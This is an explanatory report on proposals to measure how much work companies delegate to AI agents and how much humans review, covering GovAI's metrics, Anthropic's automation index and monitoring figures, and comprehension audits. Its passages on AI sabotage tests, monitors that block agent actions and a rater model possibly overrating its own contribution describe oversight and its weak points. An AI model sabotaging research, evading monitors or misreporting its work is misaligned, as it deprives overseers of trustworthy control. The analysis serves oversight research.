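# Proposals for reporting how much work is delegated to AI and how much of it humans review

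## What the statistics would count and why anyone wants them

Organisations increasingly hand whole tasks to AI systems and get back finished work, such as a piece of software, a data analysis or a report on an experiment. Several groups have proposed that organisations regularly count this work, count how much of it people check, and report the results. Most of the proposals concern developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they now use AI to do part of the work of developing AI systems, a practice called AI research automation. Other proposals cover any deploying firm, meaning any organisation that uses AI in its own operations, whoever built it. No US federal law yet requires such reports, though *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a framework that would.

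People want these statistics partly because outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do, but that measuring how much those systems speed up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though it notes that the experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

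AI already does a large volume of work in at least one company, OpenAI. In November 2026 its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cited another OpenAI figure, that the agents' working time had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, with a workday counted as eight hours of continuous running. That comes to about 46 hours of agent work each day for every researcher who might check it. Checking an hour of agent work need not take an hour, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it does take.

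### The terms

Work is delegated when a human sets the task and an AI system carries out the steps and produces the output. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets back a finished change has delegated the work, while one who types the fix and accepts a few suggested words has not. Plenty of real work falls in between. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a Centre for the Governance of AI paper that also proposes a set of indicators, Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that companies may have to build systems to track which parts of an output came from AI.

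Human review means that a person with the power to change or reject an AI output examines it, before or after it is used. The review share is the fraction of delegated outputs that a human reviewed in a given period. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the term "review-sampling rate" for the same quantity. The share depends heavily on what counts as one output. A corrected typo and a rewrite of a payment system are both code changes, and each adds one to the total.

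An escaped defect is an error in an AI output that someone found only after review, or only after use where there was no review. Errors that nobody finds are not counted, so a firm can have a low figure either because its work is excellent or because it has stopped looking for errors.

Chan and colleagues frame the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that delegated work needs and the oversight it gets. They treat oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. They also distinguish the oversight a company could provide from what it does provide, since a company with plenty of skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save money or time. Nobody can measure the gap from logs alone, because someone has to judge how much oversight a given kind of work needs, and reasonable people will differ on that.

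"Review" covers several activities that are easy to confuse in a firm's records. Reading means going through the output and judging it. Approving means authorising the output to go forward, which may take one click and no reading. If a manager approves forty changes without opening them, those approvals are not human review in the sense above, even though the manager had the power to reject every change. The firm's software would probably log these approvals in the same way as careful ones.

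Testing means running the output and comparing the result with what should happen. Tests are easy to repeat and find faults that a tired reader would miss. But they find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for, and an automated test involves no human review if nobody looks at the result. In AI-assisted review, a second AI system inspects the work and a person uses its findings. This may make the reviewer much more effective, or the reviewer may read only a summary and never the work itself. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what kind of review each sampled output received and how far AI helped with it. They warn that figures from two companies will not compare well if one counts a quick glance and the other a detailed audit. A glance is unlikely to catch mistakes in assignments that look complete, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly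 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) noted that such mistakes can take substantial human correction.

### The worry

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), described an early version of the fear behind the proposals in his post *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, from goals that are not, such as preventing crime. Machine learning favours measurable goals because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever score well. For a while, people notice when a measure has drifted from what they care about, and they fix it. As the system grows more complex, the fixes become too hard for human reasoning, and there may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Applied to delegated work,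 the worry is that AI output may grow faster than people's ability to judge it, while the visible measures (tasks finished, reviews completed, complaints received) still look good. That application is an inference from the post, which discusses profits, policing and legislation but not review volumes.

How far it holds surely depends on the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies it to a demanding case, the use of AI agents to do safety research. Many tasks there have no clear criteria for success and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so the results would contain undetected errors even if no agent set out to deceive anyone. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about alignment research that resembles ordinary empirical science, because humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating such science. Its author still suspects that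 some alignment research is harder to evaluate than work in other fields. Routine software is probably among the easier kinds of work to evaluate.

AI might also help close the gap. In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Chan and colleagues add more mundane reasons for optimism: automation could free researchers' time for checking, AI agents leave far more extensive logs than human workers do, and better systems may make fewer errors. They list about as many reasons for pessimism, including that researchers who stop doing the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. This uncertainty seems a better reason to collect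 figures than a confident forecast would be.

### Two quarters at an invented firm

Suppose a firm's AI makes 10,000 code changes in one quarter, and people spend 3,000 hours reviewing 6,000 of them. In the next quarter, the AI makes 40,000 changes, and people again spend 3,000 hours but review 12,000.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes made by AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
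| Changes that people reviewed | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Changes that nobody reviewed | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| Review share | 60% | 30% |
| Hours spent on review | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Minutes per review | 30 | 15 |
| Review minutes per change made | 18 | 4.5 |

A firm that reported only its number of reviews could truthfully say that reviews had doubled. If it reported only total review hours, readers would conclude that nothing had changed. The review share gives a better warning because it halves, but it doesn't show that each review also became half as long. Time per review does show this, but it covers only the 12,000 changes that people reviewed and leaves out the other 28,000.

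Multiplying the review share by the time per review gives the average human attention per change. This was 18 minutes in the first quarter (0.6 × 30) and 4.5 minutes in the second (0.3 × 15). Attention per change fell to a quarter of its earlier level, while the review share and the time per review each fell by half. The firm could have made its numbers look better without spending more time on review. With the same 3,000 hours, it could have kept its review share at 60% by reviewing 24,000 changes for 7.5 minutes each.

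Defect counts can mislead too. In a further set of invented numbers, 5% of the changes contain an error in both quarters, a 30-minute review catches 80% of the errors in the change under review, and a 15-minute review catches 60%. The first quarter has 500 errors. Reviewed changes contain 300 of them, and reviewers catch 240, which leaves 260 in the firm's software. The second quarter has 2,000 errors. Reviewed changes contain 600, and reviewers catch 360, which leaves 1,640. The number of errors caught has risen by half. Errors caught per hundred reviews have fallen from four to three, which a reader might well take as a sign that the AI had improved, although the example assumes it had not. The number of errors that got through has grown more than sixfold, and they will be counted as escaped defects only if and when somebody finds them.

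The difference between the two quarters could also be harmless. Perhaps the extra 30,000 changes were trivial, or reviewers picked out the riskiest ones, or new tools let them check a change as well in 15 minutes as they had in 30. A better AI would also help, but at the catch rates above, its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% to keep the number of missed errors from rising. A report therefore needs to describe what the changes were and how people chose which to review. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers report review-sampling rates alongside a test of whether oversight is meaningful. One condition of that test is whether a supervisor can still assess each action properly given the volume and speed of AI output. In a real case, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that human code review had become the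 bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

### Six choices and the main positions

Anyone who designs a reporting scheme has to settle six things.

- Who reports. Developers hold the logs of their own agents, while deploying firms see what happens once the output goes into use. Regulators and statistical agencies have no such records of their own, but they can collect figures from many firms under one set of definitions.
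- What they count. The unit might be tasks, code changes, agent hours, computing power or money, and some of these are easier to audit than others. Trends need care as well, because staff may hand over different tasks as AI improves, a caution that OpenAI attached to its own success rates.
- How often. A half-yearly report from the invented firm would have given one review share, 36%, and no sign of a fall.
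- Who sees the figures. The audience could be the public, investors, or a few officials under a duty of confidence. Firms have an obvious reason to prefer a small audience for numbers that reveal weak checking.
- Who checks them. This is the job of a verifier, an outside body that compares reported figures with a firm's own records. Even a reading of the published case can turn up problems: METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.
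- What triggers action. A trigger is a reported value, or a change in one, that obliges someone to act, whether by filing a further report, opening an inspection or halting the work. Without one, a worrying number may simply sit in a file. With one, a firm has a motive to manage the number.

The main proposals differ most over who reports the figures and who can see them. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish indicators of how far AI is accelerating AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also favours publication by developers and industry bodies, and asks Congress to legislate for transparency about how developers manage the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the largest developers file confidentially with the federal government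 every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. Government examiners would check the filings, and the public would see only summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. Chan and colleagues would start with tracking by companies and outside researchers, while governments build confidential reporting systems that might combine the figures into industry-wide totals.

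*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies deploying AI use their existing filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to tell investors about AI uses and incidents that materially affect the business. Under the remaining proposal, statistical agencies would survey firms across the economy and publish totals without naming anyone.

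## The indicators that researchers have proposed

In a comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended measuring how far leading US developers and other critical industries have automated their research and come to rely on AI. Chan and colleagues later went into much more detail in a paper that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in March 2026. They set out 14 metrics and judged how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive a company would find it. All 14 concern the development of AI, so a bank or a hospital would have to adapt them.

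Five of the metrics cover what AI systems can do and how fast the field is moving: scores on research tasks, controlled comparisons of AI with people and with mixed teams, tests for misaligned behaviour, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score, and surveys asking staff how much AI speeds them up. The surveys are cheap to run but unreliable. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get answers to such questions that match what really happened. Two more metrics concern sabotage. A company could instruct an AI system to undermine its research in a controlled test and measure what share of the attempts its oversight catches. It could also count the real incidents in which an AI system tried something similar. The other seven come closest to counting delegated work and its review.

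### Capacity, achievement and demand

To track the oversight gap, Chan and colleagues split oversight into capacity (what a company could provide), achievement (what it does provide) and demand (what the work needs). Capacity includes people's ability to understand the research, as well as the staff time and monitoring tools available to check it.

Demand for oversight grows with the volume and error rate of AI output. It also grows if AI speeds up progress, because a single decision to build the next model could then bring a larger jump in capability than it would today, making a wrong decision more serious. Since people disagree about how much oversight is enough, Chan and colleagues track only changes in demand. This sensibly avoids a dispute that is unlikely to be settled soon, but it means the metrics could show that a gap is widening without showing how wide it was to begin with.

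Figures from Anthropic show why it is useful to separate oversight achieved from demand for oversight. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times its staff intervened in a session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have stopped paying attention, which would mean oversight achieved had fallen, or the agent may have needed less correction, which would mean demand had fallen. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the second explanation, but an intervention count alone can't show which is right. OpenAI's finding that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention is similarly ambiguous, because it is evidence both that people were watching and that the agents still needed them.

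### Seven metrics for delegation and review

The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings for the seven metrics, with the paper's numbering. Chan and colleagues say less about who holds the data, so that column is partly inferred from how a company would collect it.

| Metric | What the company records | Who holds the data | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
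| AI use in high-stakes decisions (7) | How AI contributed to each major decision, and what oversight it had | The people who sign off decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's part; good and bad decisions look alike |
| Researcher time allocation (8) | Share of working time spent on each activity, including review | Time-tracking software on staff computers | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time is a poor guide to quality; thinking away from the screen leaves no trace |
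| Defects by level of review (9) | Defects in AI outputs, how severe they were, when they came to light and what review the output had | Code, review and bug records, once the company links them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Firms define "review" and "defect" differently; some errors never surface |
| Researcher headcount (11) | Number, seniority and performance of researchers, by team | Personnel departments; partly public | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and strategy also change headcount |
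| Compute distribution (12) | Computing power used for each kind of work | Staff who plan and pay for computing | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand and efficiency gains also shift the shares |
| Capital share (13) | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Finance departments | High | Moderate | A costly training run or a price rise has the same effect as automation |
| AI permission lists (14) | Which actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Teams that set access controls | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rule |

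For high-stakes decisions, a company would add a short questionnaire to its existing sign-off procedure. Whoever approves a training run, divides computing power between teams or decides to release a model would tick what AI had done: proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part had been and describe the oversight. The amount of text AI produces is a bad substitute for these answers. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but a one-page recommendation might redirect a year of research.

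The time-allocation metric uses AI software to classify what is on a researcher's screen, for instance as writing code, designing an experiment, directing an AI assistant or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. A steady move from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent reviewing directly measure effort. But those hours need to be reported alongside the volume of work, as the constant 3,000 hours at the invented firm in the previous section showed. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as only moderately feasible, even though it is fairly simple to measure, partly because staff may dislike software that monitors their screens.

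A fall in the number of researchers probably means that fewer people are able to check the work. But a steady or rising headcount doesn't show that little has been automated. People tend to become more valuable while they are the last bottleneck in a mostly automated process, so a company might keep or add researchers until automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues also propose measuring the spread of performance among researchers, estimated from things like salaries or computing budgets, since a widening spread could mean that AI is multiplying the output of those who use it best. These measures depend on who counts as a researcher. Chan and colleagues would exclude staff who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, legal and marketing staff. OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation, including some who manage projects or otherwise support the work,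 so its figures per researcher would not be comparable with those of a company that used a narrower definition.

A permission list reports a company's policy on human approval, while the decisions survey covers practice. For each type of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, the company states what human approval the AI needs by default and notes any important exceptions. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking. Users' oversight habits do change with experience, in ways a permission list would not show. According to Anthropic research summarised by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the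 agent more often, so they may be replacing one kind of oversight with another.

The two financial measures have less to do with review. Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff. If the share for its own staff grows relative to the share for customers, the company is probably delegating more of its research to AI. Capital share is computing costs divided by total research spending. A company that spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 75%. Spending another $2 billion on one large training run would raise it to 80%, even if the company delegated no more work to AI.

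### Counting defects by level of review

Of the 14, only the defect metric tracks the oversight gap directly. A company would take random samples of AI outputs, such as code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each output, it would record the details of any review, any defects found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, after review or once the output was in use. For each severity level, it would report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

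Reporting defect rates separately for each level of review matters because an overall rate can mislead badly. In an invented example, a firm examines 1,000 AI outputs in each of two periods and counts the errors that remain after any review. The error rate is 1% for outputs reviewed by a person, 3% for those reviewed only by another AI system, and 6% for those not reviewed.

| | Defect rate | Outputs, first period | Defects, first period | Outputs, second period | Defects, second period |
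|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed | 1% | 500 | 5 | 200 | 2 |
| AI-reviewed | 3% | 300 | 9 | 400 | 12 |
| Unreviewed | 6% | 200 | 12 | 400 | 24 |
| All outputs | | 1,000 | 26 (2.6%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

No group got worse, but the overall rate rises by nearly half because the firm has moved work from careful checking to lighter checking or none. Someone who saw only the overall rate might blame the AI. That rate could rise even if the AI improved. If every group's rate in the second period were a tenth lower, the overall rate would still be 3.4%, well above that of the first period.

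The breakdown also helps when the mix stays fixed. If the rate among unreviewed outputs then rose from 6% to 8%, the likely explanation would be that the AI was making more errors or that people were giving it harder work. Chan and colleagues would read that as a rise in oversight demand.

However, the difference between 1% and 6% would measure the effect of human review only if the three groups contained similar work. A sensible firm gives its reviewers the riskiest changes, so its human-reviewed outputs might have the highest defect rate of the three. To measure the effect of review, the firm would have to choose at random which outputs humans review, at least for a sample of low-risk work.

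Errors in last month's outputs have had less time to surface than errors in last year's, so the newest period will tend to appear to have the fewest. Counting only errors found within a fixed time after the work was produced, such as 90 days, would make periods comparable but would miss errors found later. This is a serious limitation for scientific papers, because a flaw may come to light only long after publication.

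### Why figures from two firms may not compare

Chan and colleagues' warning about comparing companies applies to the definition of a defect as well as that of a review. The rates in the table are exactly what would result if 6% of the firm's outputs contained an error before anyone checked them, human review caught five of every six errors, and AI review caught half. Three firms with identical work could honestly report three different trends if each defined a defect differently.

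| What the firm counts as a defect | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught during review | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Errors that got past review, or had none | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| All errors, whenever found | 6.0% | 6.0% |

One firm appears to be improving, another is getting worse and the last is standing still. Recording the stage at which each defect was found, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would let readers recover all three series, which a single headline number would not. This problem arises even for code, where they think a defect is relatively easy to define. Reasonable people disagree about whether an experimental analysis is defective at all.

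The definition of "review" is just as flexible. In the second period, the firm had 400 outputs that only an AI system reviewed. Suppose a manager read the AI's summary and clicked "approve" for half of them, and the firm counted this as human review. Its human review share would double from 20% to 40%. The defect rate in the human-reviewed group would also double, from 1% to 2%, because the reclassified outputs were checked less thoroughly. The overall defect rate would stay at 3.8%.

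Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. They measured the share of accepted changes that had at least one formal review by a person other than the author. They also measured how many comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of code, counting only the changes that people reviewed.

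For changes with no detectable AI use, the review share stayed at about 80% throughout, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. A project that reported only its review share would not have disclosed this decline. For changes with traces of AI use, comments per thousand lines fell further, to 36% of the early-2024 rate.

Bodkin and colleagues call the fall in comments suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right, since comments might also become rarer because the code is cleaner or because an AI tool has already pointed out the obvious problems. Their method also finds AI use only when it leaves a trace, so it can't always tell AI-written code from human code.

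The review share also depends on how it is averaged and which projects are included. Changes with traces of AI use typically had a review share about eight percentage points lower than the others, but the difference vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, presumably because a small number of prolific contributors accounted for it. Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, which the researchers call fleet operators, had a review share below 30% across all projects and about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Both figures are accurate, but a company would prefer to report the higher one.

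The range is even wider within a single developer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic passes every action of its research and engineering agents through an automated monitor before the action takes effect. Each week, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Anthropic could fairly say that it monitors everything these agents do, or that people examine a tiny fraction of what its monitoring flags. Neither figure includes the reading that engineers do in their ordinary work. If a competitor published "100% of outputs reviewed", it might mean review by an automated monitor, by engineers or by something else.

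Common definitions would solve part of this problem. A reporting form could require companies to report reading, approval, testing and AI-assisted review separately, and could set the unit of output and the period for finding defects. However, it could not make reviewers equally careful. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code, proposed by Cursor, a maker of coding software, but it could not do so either, because a label records who wrote a line and not how well anyone checked it. For some time, therefore, tracking a single company under fixed definitions will probably be more informative than ranking companies against each other.

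### Advice to companies, governments and outsiders

Chan and colleagues don't ask everyone to collect everything. They point each group towards metrics that others have neglected.

Companies would do most of the proposed measurement. They should compare how far AI is automating safety research and capabilities research, mainly through task scores and staff surveys. To track the effect on oversight, they should start with time allocation, permission lists and the survey of high-stakes decisions, then add sabotage incidents, and leave the defect metric until last because it takes the most effort. To measure the extent of automation, they can use headcount, compute distribution and capital share, and they already have much of this data.

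This order is practical, but the three starting points measure only how much AI is doing and how much people are checking, not whether the checking works. A company could follow the advice for a good while before it produced the one number that bears directly on the gap. The ratings are also somewhat inconsistent, since the decisions survey appears among the most feasible places to begin although its own entry rates its feasibility as low to moderate.

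Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest high-stakes decisions, sabotage incidents, compute distribution and capital share as candidates. They don't explain why they leave out defects by level of review. The reason may be that an industry total would add together numbers that mean different things.

Outside researchers can, without anyone's permission, coarsely estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn and the distribution of compute from public spending figures. They can also write the time-tracking software and design the surveys that companies would use. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol. This would make the data easier to compare and make it harder for a company to understate its automation for fear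 of government intervention.

### Replies and uptake

The most direct reply came in October 2026 from Bodkin and colleagues, who object that the metrics lag behind events and that no particular value marks the point where automation has become too risky. Chan and colleagues concede that the metrics lag, so there may be little time left to act by the time a trend looks alarming. They add that AI might automate every part of research except one, such as choosing its general direction, and the people doing that part would still limit the pace of progress. Automating that last part could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

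Bodkin and colleagues also object that the figures companies publish don't measure understanding. An engineer may intervene in an agent's work five times because the results look wrong and still have no idea how the code works. The researchers propose a comprehension audit instead. An independent expert picks an important piece of work, calls in the people responsible at short notice, and asks them to explain its design, its behaviour and how it fails, without help from AI. If they can't, releases that depend on the work stop until somebody can.

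The number of audits needed is manageable if failures are common. If a quarter of a company's work would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has no real-world track record yet and that its grading rules are immature.

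Audits and defect counts both seem necessary. A team might explain its work fluently and still let through many errors, which an audit could easily miss. If a team released sound code that none of its members understood, its defect counts would look excellent until something broke. Bodkin and colleagues would use review statistics to decide where to audit, then use the audit results to test whether those statistics indicate understanding.

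No developer appears to have adopted the 14 metrics as a set. OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research sorts agents' work using categories from the research group Epoch AI and doesn't mention the GovAI paper, but its figures on agent use, success and intervention overlap with some of the metrics. Anthropic's figures from the same month also overlap with them. They include an index of how much research Claude leads and a partial figure for compute distribution: about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July, according to Mint.

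Both companies say they want comparable figures from others. OpenAI hopes its methods will help the field move towards shared standards, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standard methods exist yet, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Neither OpenAI's account nor the press reports of Anthropic's figures include defect rates by level of review.

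## The case for publication by AI developers themselves

Developers could publish the figures themselves. They hold the agents' logs and the approval records, and they employ the people who can explain both, so they need no new powers to collect the data. They can also start at once and move faster than most legislatures. Epoch AI published a list of AI research tasks and a scale for rating them on 17 June 2026, and Anthropic published figures using the scale three months later, on 17 September.

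A company can also change its measures as the work changes, which matters while nobody is sure what to count. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of memos that summarise a project's results. Human researchers need them, but AI systems may have other ways of passing on what they found. A company could drop memo-writing from its next set of figures, but if a regulation listed the task, companies would keep reporting it until somebody amended the regulation.

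### What the Institute for Progress wants companies to share

In the first of its 23 recommendations, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls on companies, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, to voluntarily publish five kinds of information: measures of general AI capability and what drives it, scores on the skills that AI research requires, each company's use of AI in research, its risk management and any incidents, and the document that sets out how its models should behave.

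As part of reporting on each company's own use of AI, IFP asks for the scale and sophistication of the tasks it delegates to AI, and how often people review or intervene in each type of task. The breakdown by type is a good idea, because a company that carefully checks small bug fixes but hardly checks changes to a training run could still report a respectable overall share of work reviewed. IFP also asks how research staffing is changing, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far the company's internal models are ahead of its released ones.

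Companies may object that this information is commercially sensitive. IFP thinks the problem is manageable because most leading developers in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already, and it thinks the public interest in learning about a company's own automation outweighs the commercial cost. It makes an exception for some recent breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies don't know about.

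IFP nevertheless recommends against a legal mandate for these statistics, so developers would have to be persuaded to publish them. It asks employees to press their own managers to do so. This may be more realistic than it sounds, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

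### Anthropic's automation index

The fullest example of voluntary publication so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. It covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements.

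For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, using Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI modelled its approach on O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own tasks are too coarse to use here. One task for computer scientists, for example, is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI instead listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. The category for running things includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping the service to customers stable.

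| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not used) | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 (marginal) | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join up the pieces |
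| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output |
| 5 (autonomous) | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* described 90% of the work as involving Claude in some capacity, which is a weaker claim because work at levels 1 and 2 also involves AI.

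Mint reported that Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to do the rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cast doubt on the company's evidence from staff surveys, the obvious alternative. An AI rater can also read far more records than a panel of people.

Using AI to evaluate AI-generated work has its own risks, however, which Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today. Claude might overrate its own contribution or accept an engineer's exaggerated claim in a Slack channel. Measuring a trend also requires the same rater throughout, since a newer model might grade the February records differently. People could rate a random sample of the same work, and Anthropic could publish how often they agreed with the model.

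The headline figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. If Claude leads 26% of the work and more than 90% is at level 3 or above, then at least 64% is at level 3. A slightly more lenient rater who moved a tenth of that work up a level would raise the figure from 26% to about 32% for the same work. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to make them.

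The levels describe people's behaviour as well as AI's ability. If a team stopped correcting and approving Claude's output, its work would move from level 4 towards level 5 even if Claude had not improved. A rising index could therefore mean better AI, more trusting staff or both. Level 4 doesn't guarantee human review, because people can approve an output without reading it.

Before the index existed, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a different complaint, that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a research team does 100 units of work, all led by people. It then gets an AI system to do 35 units of minor work that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led at the start.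 Redwood Research had made a similar point about code in an earlier post, arguing that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. There's no evidence that Anthropic's 26% arose this way, but the share alone can't rule it out. Publishing the total volume of work beside the share would help.

### The monitoring figures

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month and found that the automated monitor described in the previous section had blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to at least 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day.

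The rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a low rate could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what it should have caught. A controlled sabotage test of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would help distinguish between these explanations.

None of these figures gives the share of Claude's outputs that a person examined. The closest is the number of cases that reach people through the second monitoring system, about 50 a week. This system flags 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people see about one in every one to two million through this system. The figures leave out engineers' ordinary reading of outputs, so they don't show how often humans review each type of task, which IFP wants reported.

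The 6% share of computing power for safety work, mentioned in the previous section, covers all AI research and development. For the part that AI drives, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers both estimates conservative and warns that some safety research needs expert attention more than computing power. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported the two numbers as a range for "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work, so someone who read only that account would misunderstand what Anthropic had measured.

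### Anthropic's study of its own staff

A month later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence about human attention. It combined the company's employment and AI-use records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. In August, interactive agents (those an employee directs) worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed that each person worked 40 hours a week. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Someone who kept six agents running at once for a whole working week would therefore match the company's ratio. Diario TI cautioned that this doesn't mean the agents did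 six times as much useful work.

The study's most useful figure for judging human review is Wilmers and colleagues' estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything the agents write. That is about 20 hours in a 40-hour week, before anyone tests or corrects anything. An employee who set aside four hours a week for reading could cover at most a fifth of the output. Much of the text is probably working notes that nobody needs to read, so reading a low share wouldn't necessarily be careless. But most staff clearly can't read everything, and complete review will become even less feasible if agent hours keep growing faster than human hours.

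The agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and Diario TI reported the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, made a different claim, that 80% of session delays result from waiting for people. The session-time figure fits better with Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, who took from the study that agents wait for longer than they work.

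Hochstein, who writes about software failures, also noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The same question applies to oversight, since an agent waiting for someone to check its work may be idle for a good reason. A company could cut the waiting by giving people better tools for checking or by letting agents continue without asking, and agent hours would rise either way.

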